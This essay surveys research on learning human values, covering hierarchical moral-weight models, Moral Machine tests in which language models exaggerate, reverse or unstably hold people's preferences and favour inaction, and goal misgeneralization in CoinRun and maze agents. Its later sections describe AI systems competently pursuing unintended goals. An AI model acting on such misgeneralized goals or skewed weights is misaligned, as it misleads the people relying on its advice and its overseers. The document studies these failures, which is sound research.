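A learner has to work backward from such decisions to the weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give it a hierarchical model:

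| Level | Content | How the learner gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Which option a person picks | Observes them |
| Person (local parameters) | That person's weights on the six principles | Infers them |
| Group (population parameters) | The average weights in the group, and how much members vary | Infers the average; the simulations fix the variation |
| Form | The six principles and the utility formula | Has them from the start |

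The form greatly reduces what there is to learn. A society of 1,000 people has 999,000 values of aᵢⱼ but only 6,000 weights. The learner can also predict how someone will treat a newcomer once it knows how the two are related.

In the simulations, a learner observed up to 2,000 decisions in a society of 20 agents split into two groups. No two decisions were the same, and most were made by the learner's own kin and group. It quickly estimated these agents' weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group's. It also had to infer who had cooperative relationships with whom. It soon worked out who belonged to the wider cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate on one-to-one relationships, which were rare.

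Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also model how people develop their own values. Learners move their weights toward those of people they value, and adjust them to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, a father who is prejudiced against gay people may learn that his child is gay. He can make his principles consistent with his love for the child by putting less weight on his group and more on people in general, which changes the parameters. Or he could redraw the boundary of his group to include the child, which changes the form. The simulations allow only changes to the parameters. When a quarter of the agents in each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, concern for people in general and for the wider cooperative community became dominant within three generations. When agents mostly became attached to people they already dealt with, the same shift took about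 ten generations.

The idea that people share moral principles but set them differently is older than this model. It comes from Noam Chomsky's theory that all human languages share certain principles and differ in a limited number of parameters, such as whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Children hear too little speech to work out a grammar from nothing, but perhaps enough to set the parameters. Some moral psychologists argue that children are likewise born with moral principles and that their surroundings set the parameters. Critics reply that Chomsky's theory doesn't fit the evidence even for languages. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues draw the same comparison but need to assume only that people are born inclined to give the welfare of others some weight. They leave open where the six principles come from.

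### Predicting people from eight answers

The simulations show that a learner who already has the form can find the weights, but not that human values have this form, because the agents' choices came from the same formula. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar model on real answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models.

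Each dilemma involves some mix of 20 characters, such as a female doctor, an old man or a dog, who may be passengers or pedestrians and may be crossing against a red light. The model translates these characters and circumstances into 18 more abstract features, such as being young, female or a doctor. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and the probability that respondent i chooses to swerve is

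P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)),

where U is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course. Each respondent's weights come from a bell curve around a group norm. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who care more about infants also care more about pregnant women, then an answer about one is evidence about the other.

Kim and colleagues used answers from 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They took samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and tested it on their other five. Eight yes-or-no answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model had to rely partly on what it learned from other people. Kim and colleagues compared it with three simpler models.

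| Model | Weights apply to | Weights differ between people | Learns from other people | More accurate with more respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights on characters | Characters | No | Yes | Yes |
| One set of weights on features | Features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate weights for each person | Features | Yes | No | No |
| Hierarchical model | Features | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The abstract features, the individual weights and the group norm in the hierarchical model each produced gains. The model was not fitted to response times, but in a sample of 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas for which its probability was closer to 50 percent.

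This is good evidence that people's answers to these dilemmas have enough in common for a learner to predict one person's answers partly from other people's. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the last five dilemmas were of the same kind as the first eight. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether weights learned from one type of dilemma carry over to another.

### What pooling costs an unusual group

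Learning from other people has a price for those who are unlike them. Suppose a learner estimates how much weight various groups give to some consideration. The average across all groups is 0, and one group's true weight is 2. The learner combines the group's own data with the prior from all the groups, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

estimate = (own precision × own average + prior precision × overall average) / (own precision + prior precision).

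If the group's own data indicate the correct value of 2 and the two precisions are equal, the estimate is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, which loses half of the group's difference from 0.

The learner's pooling is reasonable because it lowers the average error across groups. Suppose the groups' true weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each group's own data have a typical error of 1. Using only a group's own data gives an average squared error of 1. Pooling gives (d² + 1) / 4, where d is the group's distance from the overall average. Averaged over all groups, this is 0.5, half the error without pooling. But for the group at 2 it is 1.25, which is worse than no pooling. Pooling also increases the error for every other group more than 1.73 from the average. Together, these groups make up about 8 percent of the total.

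The loss is greater when the other groups are more alike. If their weights vary only half as much, the prior is four times as precise as the unusual group's own data, and the estimate falls to 0.4. More data from the unusual group reduces the loss. With nine times as much, the estimate in the first example rises from 1 to 1.8. The error is therefore in the local parameters, but unlike ordinary noise, it always pulls the estimate toward the majority.

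A developer who measured only average accuracy would see pooling as an improvement and might never notice this drawback. The simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues couldn't reveal it either, because they contained two groups of equal size with similar values. The researchers leave several questions for later work, including whether learners would absorb a minority's values into the majority's.

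### Values linked by means and ends

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks for the form in how people's values depend on one another. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin and knows nothing about their experience with scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. If people value many things as means to a smaller number of ends, a learner can infer values that a person has never expressed or even thought about.

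His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against the flu. She doesn't value the injection for itself but because she expects it to protect her. In general, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and the xᵢ are other outcomes that it makes more or less likely. The impact on an outcome x is the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't, which simplifies to

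Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what causes what. Suppose Miriam considers having the flu 100 units worse than not having it, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent. The impact is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If she also dislikes the injection by 1 unit, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth −1, and she would skip the vaccine.

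A learner that had recorded only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would get the second case wrong. De Font-Reaulx criticizes much research on learning values from behavior for this, because it represents a person's values as a utility for each outcome. Those utilities can cover both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but they can't express that Miriam wants to be vaccinated because she wants to be free of flu. In his account, the form consists of the ends and the causal links between them, and the parameters are the probabilities and the values of the ends.

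The argument is plausible for scorpions and epidemics, which threaten things that nearly everyone wants. It is less useful when ends conflict. Knowing that someone values both privacy and safety doesn't determine whether they would accept a new surveillance camera, because that depends on how much they value each. The learner also has to account for beliefs. If Miriam refuses the vaccine, she may care little about the flu, or she may believe that vaccines don't work. A learner that confuses these explanations will misjudge how she would respond to a different treatment. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke because they think it is harmless.

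### Does a consideration keep its weight?

Moral particularists, philosophers led by Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality is best understood through general principles. They argue mainly from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favor of an action in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of humor, which is usually a reason to make a remark, but only if the audience is receptive. Humor may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and may count for more than usual if the mood is too somber. If holism is true of everything people care about, no consideration has a fixed weight for a learner to find.

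Data from the Moral Machine partly support the particularists. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, studied about 15 million decisions between two sets of pedestrians. One of their models gave each character a fixed weight, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network that could combine the same information in any way. The simple model did better with little data, but the network did better with enough data, so the fixed weights missed something systematic about how people judge.

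But Agrawal and colleagues closed much of the gap between the simple model and the network by adding features that mark how the two sides differ, for instance in age or sex. In an earlier report on the project, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), adding six features brought the simple model's accuracy to 77.1 percent, almost level with the network. Giving the same features to the network helped only when data were scarce, which suggests that the network learns them without help when it has more data.

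Generalists, the particularists' opponents, also argue that even if considerations interact, the interactions may follow rules. For the funny remark, one could multiply the weight on humor by 1 if the audience is receptive and by 0 if the remark is offensive. This form is more complicated, but a learner could still acquire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument that people could not judge new cases as well as they do unless a limited number of considerations interacted in regular ways. Particularists reply that moral judgment is more like perception or a skill, and that nobody needs principles to exercise it. Dancy calls principles "at best crutches" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

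Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples don't involve ultimate reasons. People value humor largely as a means to pleasure, and the formula for Miriam's vaccination shows how the value of a means can change sign while the weights of the ends stay the same. Suppose amusing people is worth 5 and hurting them is worth −20. At a party, a joke has an 80 percent chance of amusing people and a 2 percent chance of hurting them, so telling it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 3.6. At a funeral, it has a 30 percent chance of amusing people and a 60 percent chance of hurting them, so telling it is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.6 × 20 = −10.5.

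This reply works only if the ends themselves are stable. Crisp thinks that some are, and argues that making an animal suffer always counts against an action. Pleasure is a harder case, because many people think that enjoying someone else's pain makes an act worse. The generalist can restrict the principle to pleasure without malice, and the particularist can look for another exception. The dispute matters less for a learner than for a philosopher, because a learner only needs a principle with few enough exceptions that examples from some cases help with others. The Moral Machine data suggest that exceptions are rare enough for this in one narrow kind of dilemma.

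Holism complicates the test of changing one consideration to see whether a system responds. If a remark is offensive, making it funnier may rightly leave the system's judgment of it unchanged. A tester who tried only offensive remarks would conclude that the system ignores humor, so the test has to cover several contexts.

### When the concepts stop applying

The forms described here are simple partly because they rely on complex concepts that the learner already has. A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, estimates that learning values from demonstrations would take about 200 times fewer examples if values had 10 dimensions instead of 1,000. It cites as a hopeful sign that a few directions in a language model's internal activity seem to account for much of its alignment with human preferences. A commenter replied that a model might also have a single direction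 for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only to a system that already understands elephants.

In a new situation, a concept that worked well under an old description of the world can also split into several as the description becomes finer. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this *model splintering*. For example, the idea of honor once guided much of people's conduct, but it has since split into several ideas that imply different courses of action.

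Kinship shows why changing the weights cannot solve the problem. The model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues takes as input whether or not two people are kin. In most families, genetic descent, upbringing and legal status go together, so a learner can identify kin without knowing which of them matters. A sperm donor and a child he has never met are related only by genetic descent. If the learner counts them as kin, it predicts that the donor owes the child what he owes his other children. If it doesn't, it predicts that he owes the child no more than he owes a stranger. Changing the weight on kin would not determine which prediction is right, and it would also change how he should treat his brothers.

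Drawing a green marble from one of Goodman's bags raises a similar question about which belief to extend, but there, drawing more marbles would reveal the bag's mix of colors. People may not yet have a view about what donors owe, and if they don't, asking them more questions can't reveal one.

When a concept doesn't clearly apply to a new case, the ends that a value serves can sometimes show how to extend it. If people value kinship because parents and children depend on each other's care, a sperm or egg donor and the resulting child hardly count as kin. If they value it because of shared descent, the two do count. But the concepts that define those ends can break down too. Happiness is a clear enough goal today, but it would be much less clear if technology could rewrite what makes a person happy.

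Another reply is that a learner should keep the examples from which it learned. Once a system has reduced many cases to a weight on kin, it can't recover what those cases had in common. *Communicating concepts in value learning*, another forum post, proposes storing the examples and applying them again whenever the system's understanding of the world changes. A commenter objected that an AI system given millions of examples of good and bad burritos might still make one with a tiny self-replicating machine inside. It would resemble the good burritos in every respect the examples covered, because none of the bad ones contained such a machine.

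Armstrong suggests that a system should look for several natural ways to extend its values, and ask for guidance or act cautiously when they conflict. This would catch the donor case if the system notices that the donor is related to the child by descent but did not raise the child, but it would not catch a difference that the system has no concept for.

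## Do language models rank values correctly and weight them wrongly?

The Moral Machine's driving dilemmas have become a common test for language models, partly because people have already answered them about 40 million times. A model that considers the same factors as people but weights them wrongly should differ from people's answers in a recognizable way.

The dilemmas vary in nine attributes: whether the potential victims are humans or pets, how many there are, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are pedestrians or passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

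### From choices to weights

Conjoint analysis measures how much each attribute matters by varying all of them at random, so that on average the other attributes favor neither side. In dilemmas that set younger characters against older ones, the effect of age is the share of decisions that spare the younger minus the share that spare the older. Among people this effect is about 0.5, which means they spare the younger characters about 75 percent of the time. An effect of 1 would mean always sparing the younger, and a negative effect would mean a preference for the older.

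An effect is not yet a value weight, because it can never exceed 1, however large the weight. The logistic model of people's answers gives a way to convert one into the other. If two groups differ in a single attribute, an effect E corresponds to a weight of

w = ln((1 + E) / (1 − E)).

In most dilemmas several attributes differ at once, so the conversion is only approximate.

Suppose people's weights are 0.85 for sparing the larger group and 0.5 each for sparing the younger and sparing those who obey the law. The table shows how often people and three faulty models would each spare the larger group.

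| The larger group is | People | All weights tripled | Weight on age cut to 0.1 | Law ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otherwise the same as the smaller | 70% | 93% | 70% | 70% |
| older | 59% | 74% | 68% | 59% |
| older, and crossing illegally | 46% | 39% | 56% | 59% |

Tripling all the weights turns a split of 70 to 30 into 93 to 7, but it keeps the ratios between them the same, so the same option always wins. A wrong ratio changes the winner in some trade-offs, as in the last row. The model that ignores the law gives the same answer to the last two dilemmas, and no change to its other weights would make those answers differ.

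### What the driving dilemmas show

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 up to 50,000 dilemmas each. Most of the models shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones, but GPT-4 held several preferences more strongly than people do. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often gave the false answer that fewer people would die. If that was the real reason, PaLM 2 valued lives but misread the cases, and the misreading appeared as a negative weight in the conjoint analysis.

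*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. GPT-4 comes fairly close to simply exaggerating people's preferences. Its effects imply weights at least twice people's for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, about twice for obeying the law, about four times for women over men and about five times for pedestrians over passengers. The last two multiples are uncertain because people's effects there are only about 0.1. But GPT-4 also slightly preferred to spare less fit characters, whereas people prefer to spare fitter ones. Exaggeration can't explain this difference, because multiplying a weight by a positive number can't change its sign.

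Most versions of its successor, GPT-4o, fit the pattern less well.

| Preference for sparing | Effect in people | Effect in GPT-4o | GPT-4o's weight as a multiple of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | over 0.5 | over 5 |
| Those who obey the law | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Larger groups | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7 | about 1 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 1 |
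| The younger | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The fitter | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

No single factor accounts for these multiples, and rounding can't explain the spread. If the car must hit either a young person crossing illegally or an old person crossing legally, these weights imply that people would spare the young person 56 percent of the time and GPT-4o would do so 14 percent of the time. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku departed further, reversing people's preferences by favoring passengers over pedestrians, people of low status over those of high status, and the less fit over the fit.

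The larger models therefore mostly agree with people about the heaviest considerations, though they often exaggerate them. They get many of the relative weights wrong, and sometimes the direction of the lighter considerations too. It is harder to show that a model lacks a consideration altogether. In later versions of GPT-3.5, age had an average effect near zero, but that could also come from preferences that cancel out across cases.

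The comparison shows only how the models differ from the people who visited the website, and not every difference is a moral mistake. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic factors, and by that standard age, sex and fitness should have zero weight.

### Size, updates and a misleading score

Ahmad and Takemoto measure each model's distance from people as the square root of the summed squared differences between their nine effects. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, though open-source models with more than 10 billion network weights also had a median of 0.9. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6.

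Updates did not reliably help. The distance rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates of Google's small Gemma 2B model, and from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1 of Meta's Llama 8B. One update to Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its effect for pedestrians over passengers from −0.7 to 0.7.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured the same distance for 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion network weights. Distance fell in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, or about 21 percent for every tenfold increase in size, so halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, but mainly when they were small. In the fitted equation, their advantage is about 30 percent at 1 billion weights and 9 percent at 100 billion. Release date made no further difference,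 but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

These distances are hard to interpret because they combine errors in a model's priorities with errors in how strongly it weights them. A model that chose at random would have effects of zero everywhere and a distance of about 1.1, which is better than the median open-source model. A model whose weights were all three times as large as people's would have the right ratios but still a distance of about 1.0. Since a model with the right priorities can score nearly the same as a model with none, a falling distance doesn't show which kind of error is shrinking.

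### Adjusting to countries and people

A harder test is whether a model can change its value weights to suit a place. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) replaced the question of whom to spare with whom a robot should help first, such as three dementia patients or one, or a child or a grandparent. They put nine such scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and collected 57,600 decisions.

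On the Moral Machine, people in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico all favor larger groups, the young and people of higher status on balance, but to different degrees. If that carries over to robots, the four countries share a form and differ in their local parameters. Ng and Kasneci compared the countries in pairs to test whether the models favored an option more strongly for the country where people did. The share of pairs the models ordered correctly exceeded the share they ordered incorrectly by only 8.6 percentage points. Mistral Large did best, with a margin of 31.5 points.

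Many of the failures were ties. In 163 of 576 sets of 100 answers, the model did not distinguish the country from the other three, and in 143 of these it chose the larger, younger or higher-status side all 100 times. The models may have ignored the country, but exaggerated weights alone could produce the same result. If two countries split 60 to 40 and 70 to 30, multiplying the weights by ten gives 98 percent and 99.98 percent, which are hard to tell apart in 100 answers.

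In at least 158 of the 576 sets, the model mostly chose the side that people in all four countries disfavor on balance, which exaggeration can't explain. In 9 of 16 versions of a rehabilitation scenario, GPT-4o always helped a homeless patient before a chief executive, but in 14 of 16 versions of a rebooking scenario, it always helped a celebrity before an ordinary traveler. A fixed weight on status can't produce both results, so either the weight depends on the context, as particularists would expect, or GPT-4o was responding to something else, such as the homeless patient's greater need.

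Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) varied the person instead of the country in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They told GPT-4o to answer as, for example, a conservative or a progressive, and measured the distance between the two sets of effects. The distance was 0.48, compared with 0.12 between real conservatives and progressives. GPT-4o's older and younger personas, however, differed by only 0.06, compared with 0.33 between real older and younger people. In the hierarchical model's terms, GPT-4o has the wrong population parameters, both for how much people differ and for which traits they differ by.

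The progressive persona also favored people of lower status, but every group of real people in the data favored higher status. GPT-4o may exaggerate a persona when told to mirror it, so the experiment doesn't show what it would predict if asked directly how progressives answer.

### Doing nothing, and the price of a life

Traffic dilemmas cover only a small part of moral life. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used dilemmas about matters such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. It compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their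 advice. Both tendencies appeared again in everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit.

In a logistic model, the bias toward inaction and the bias toward answering "no" are each a constant added to the utility. Asking every question in two wordings, one where "no" means inaction and one where "yes" does, separates them. Suppose a model recommends inaction 90 percent of the time with the first wording and 60 percent with the second. The log odds are 2.2 and 0.4. Their average, 1.3, measures the bias toward inaction, and half their difference, 0.9, measures the bias toward "no". People also favor inaction in many dilemmas, so the models' stronger preference for it is an error of weight. The bias toward "no" is an error of form, since people didn't show it and the word has no bearing on what is right.

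Researchers can also divide one weight by another to get an exchange rate. If each extra life saved adds 0.2 to the utility of an option and sparing a child instead of an adult adds 0.6, then sparing the child counts as much as saving three extra lives. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred such rates from language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, including rates between lives in different countries. A small error in the smaller weight can change the rate a lot. If a change of wording lowered the weight of an extra life from 0.2 to 0.1, the rate would double to six.

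Changes in wording can have effects at least that large. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave several models Moral Machine dilemmas in 16 formats with the same meaning. They did not study exchange rates, but they found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 13 percent of the dilemmas.

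But its instability was uneven. Oh and Demberg took dilemmas that differed in a single attribute and compared the answers to three versions of each. A model guessing at random would give mixed answers 75 percent of the time.

| Attribute | Mixed answers from Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of characters | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Sex | 70% |

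Llama 3.1 70B has a fairly stable preference for humans over pets and for larger groups, but its choices between men and women are close to random. For this model, an exchange rate between pets and humans might therefore reflect a real preference, while one between men and women would probably reflect how the question was worded.

### Do extreme answers come from extreme values?

The extreme answers may come from how researchers ask the questions, or from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, rather than from the values the model has learned.

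The original dilemmas are part of the problem. Oh and Demberg found that in Takemoto's 2023 set, choosing Case 1 meant saving the larger group about three times out of four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor saving more people, with an effect of about 0.5. The later studies by Ahmad and Takemoto followed the same procedure, so some of their smaller effects may also come from the order of the options, though order alone can't produce GPT-4's effects of more than 0.9. Ng and Kasneci always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first. They checked for bias by lowering every score by 5 or 10 percentage points, which would not reveal an order effect as large as those Oh and Demberg found.

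The sampling method can also make a slight preference look absolute. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages at a temperature of zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. A model that gives sparing the humans a 51 percent probability in every dilemma will then spare them every time. GPT-4o mini's answers were close to all-or-nothing on most attributes, but this alone doesn't show that its underlying preferences were extreme. Llama 3.1 70B came close to people's percentages on everything except sex under the same conditions, so the sampling method doesn't force every model to extremes.

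There is also a problem with comparing one model to many people. A human split of 70 to 30 could come from 100 people who would each spare the larger group 70 percent of the time, or from 70 who always would and 30 who never would. In the second case, each person is as rigid as GPT-4, and the average is moderate because people disagree. A model that always gives the majority's answer resembles one person with a firm view, and its fault, if it has one, is that it doesn't represent the minority. The websites' totals alone can't distinguish these cases, but fitting the hierarchical model to individual answers showed that people differ in their weights, so some of the gap between models and people comes from disagreement among people.

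The evidence that chatbot training plays a part is stronger. In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no", but the version with only its initial training on text and the one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. In a related result, Jin and colleagues found that altering four open models to stop them from refusing sensitive questions moved their answers closer to people's.

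This explains where some of the errors come from, but it doesn't make them superficial. People use the chatbot, and its strong bias toward inaction affects its advice whatever the underlying network has learned about human values. The rival explanation also doesn't account for the reversed preferences. A format that exaggerates every answer would strengthen GPT-4o's preference for fit people, not turn it into a preference for less fit people. Training against discrimination could reverse the preference, but it would do so by changing the weight itself.

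### How much would softer answers fix?

If exaggeration were the only error, dividing all of a model's weights by the right number would remove it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried almost exactly this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to match the distribution of Americans' answers to survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects. Jo measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move between answers and how far.

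| Correction | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, tested on new questions | 0.13 |

Temperature scaling can correct only exaggeration, because it never changes the order of the answers. Using a single temperature for all questions removed less than a quarter of the distance between the model's answers and people's. Choosing the best temperature for each question removed half, but required knowing people's answers in advance. The other half comes from errors that temperature scaling cannot fix, such as ranking an unpopular answer above a popular one. Fine-tuning did nearly as well as the per-question temperatures on questions left out of training, because it can also change the order.

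Jo then fine-tuned the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination brought the answers closer to people's. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, which suggests that the model learned something about how opinions go together. But some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to spread its answers more evenly, which any of the topics could have taught it. Jo did not test this by comparing the gains with those from a single change of temperature.

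## When a capable agent pursues the wrong goal, is the form wrong or the parameters?

Goal misgeneralization looks like a different kind of failure from the wrong value weights in the driving dilemmas. It occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, even though its training rewarded the intended one. The standard example comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

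CoinRun is a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. The network earned reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

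The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training agents with the coin moved in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. The 100,000 levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, and, as in meta-training, variety of one kind did not make up for a lack of another.

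Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. If we test what an agent takes into account by changing one consideration and watching its behavior, this agent does not take the coin into account. It has the wrong variable as its goal, so the error is one of form.

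### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. The probability of the path under the first explanation is a sum over possible goals R:

p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | R) p(R).

A similar sum over sets of rules gives p(path | device). The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p(path | agent) is higher than p(path | device). The researchers tested this on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a mostly random path. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to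 do the task well.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest definition of goal misgeneralization. It calls training conditions ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behavior is best for both. An agent misgeneralizes if its behavior is the best possible for the intended goal in training, but in new conditions is the best possible for another goal and very bad for the intended one. The paper proves that if training does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in ambiguous conditions, it may produce one that misgeneralizes. The proof does not show how likely this is.

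None of these definitions requires the form of the goal to be wrong. In an example from Shah and colleagues, only the parameters are wrong. A program learns to book flights from a traveler's past choices, scoring each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The traveler's true weights on these are −1, −5 and −3. But in both past choices the traveler took the only nonstop flight, so weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit equally well. With these, the program would rank an expensive nonstop night flight above a cheap nonstop day flight. The program uses the right features, and one observed choice between two nonstop day flights at different prices would rule out the positive weight on price. This example also belongs to the field's history, and it is hypothetical and involves no neural network.

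### What one displaced coin should do

A short calculation shows why more levels of the same kind could not have helped in CoinRun. Consider a learner with two hypotheses, that reward comes from reaching the coin and that it comes from reaching the right-hand end. Each level multiplies the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(reward seen | coin) / P(reward seen | right-hand end).

When the coin is at the end, both hypotheses predict the same reward at the same moment. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so after 100,000 levels the odds still equal the prior odds.

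Moving the coin away from the end of the level lets the learner tell the two hypotheses apart. Suppose it touches a coin in the middle of a level and receives the reward. Allowing a 1 percent chance of error, the probability of this is 0.99 if the coin earns the reward and 0.01 if reaching the end does, so the odds in favor of the coin rise by a factor of 99. They would rise by the same factor if the learner ran past the coin and found no reward at the end.

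| Displaced coins seen | Probability that the coin is the goal, starting from even odds | Starting from 1,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

Even a learner strongly biased toward the right-hand end needs only about three displaced coins, provided that it finds out where the reward is. If it sees a displaced coin but doesn't learn where the reward is, it can tell that the two goals now lead to different places, but not which goal is correct. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized correctly when it continued to learn in the test levels without reward information. If this analysis is right, that agent's preference for the coin must have come from assumptions built into its algorithm.

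### What the networks needed

Langosco and colleagues' 2 percent share was 2,000 of 100,000 levels. They tried no smaller share above zero, so fewer levels might have been enough. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that small shares can fail. They trained agents in three kinds of maze, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In two of the three, standard training led to the wrong goal unless the intended and unintended goals required different behavior in at least about 10 percent of levels. In the third, about 1 percent was enough.

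Their explanation is that standard training maximizes average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore never correct this behavior. An alternative method keeps training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward. When the cheese was elsewhere in 1 percent of levels, every version of this method produced agents that went for the cheese. The method works only if developers can generate such levels and reward the right behavior in them.

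The Bayesian learner in the table is also unusually quick, because it considers only two hypotheses and treats each reward as strong evidence. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyze a learner that weighs reward against the complexity of the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. After n episodes it favors the policy with the lowest value of, approximately,

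nG + λ ln n,

where G is the average reward lost per episode and λ measures the policy's complexity. Suppose that going to the cheese has a λ 10 higher than going to the corner, and that missing the cheese costs 1 unit of reward. If the corner policy misses it in 1 percent of episodes, the learner switches to the cheese after about 9,100 episodes, including 91 misses. At 10 percent it switches after about 650 episodes, including 65 misses. Each miss changes the odds by a factor of only 2.7 instead of 99, and the learner also has to overcome the penalty for complexity.

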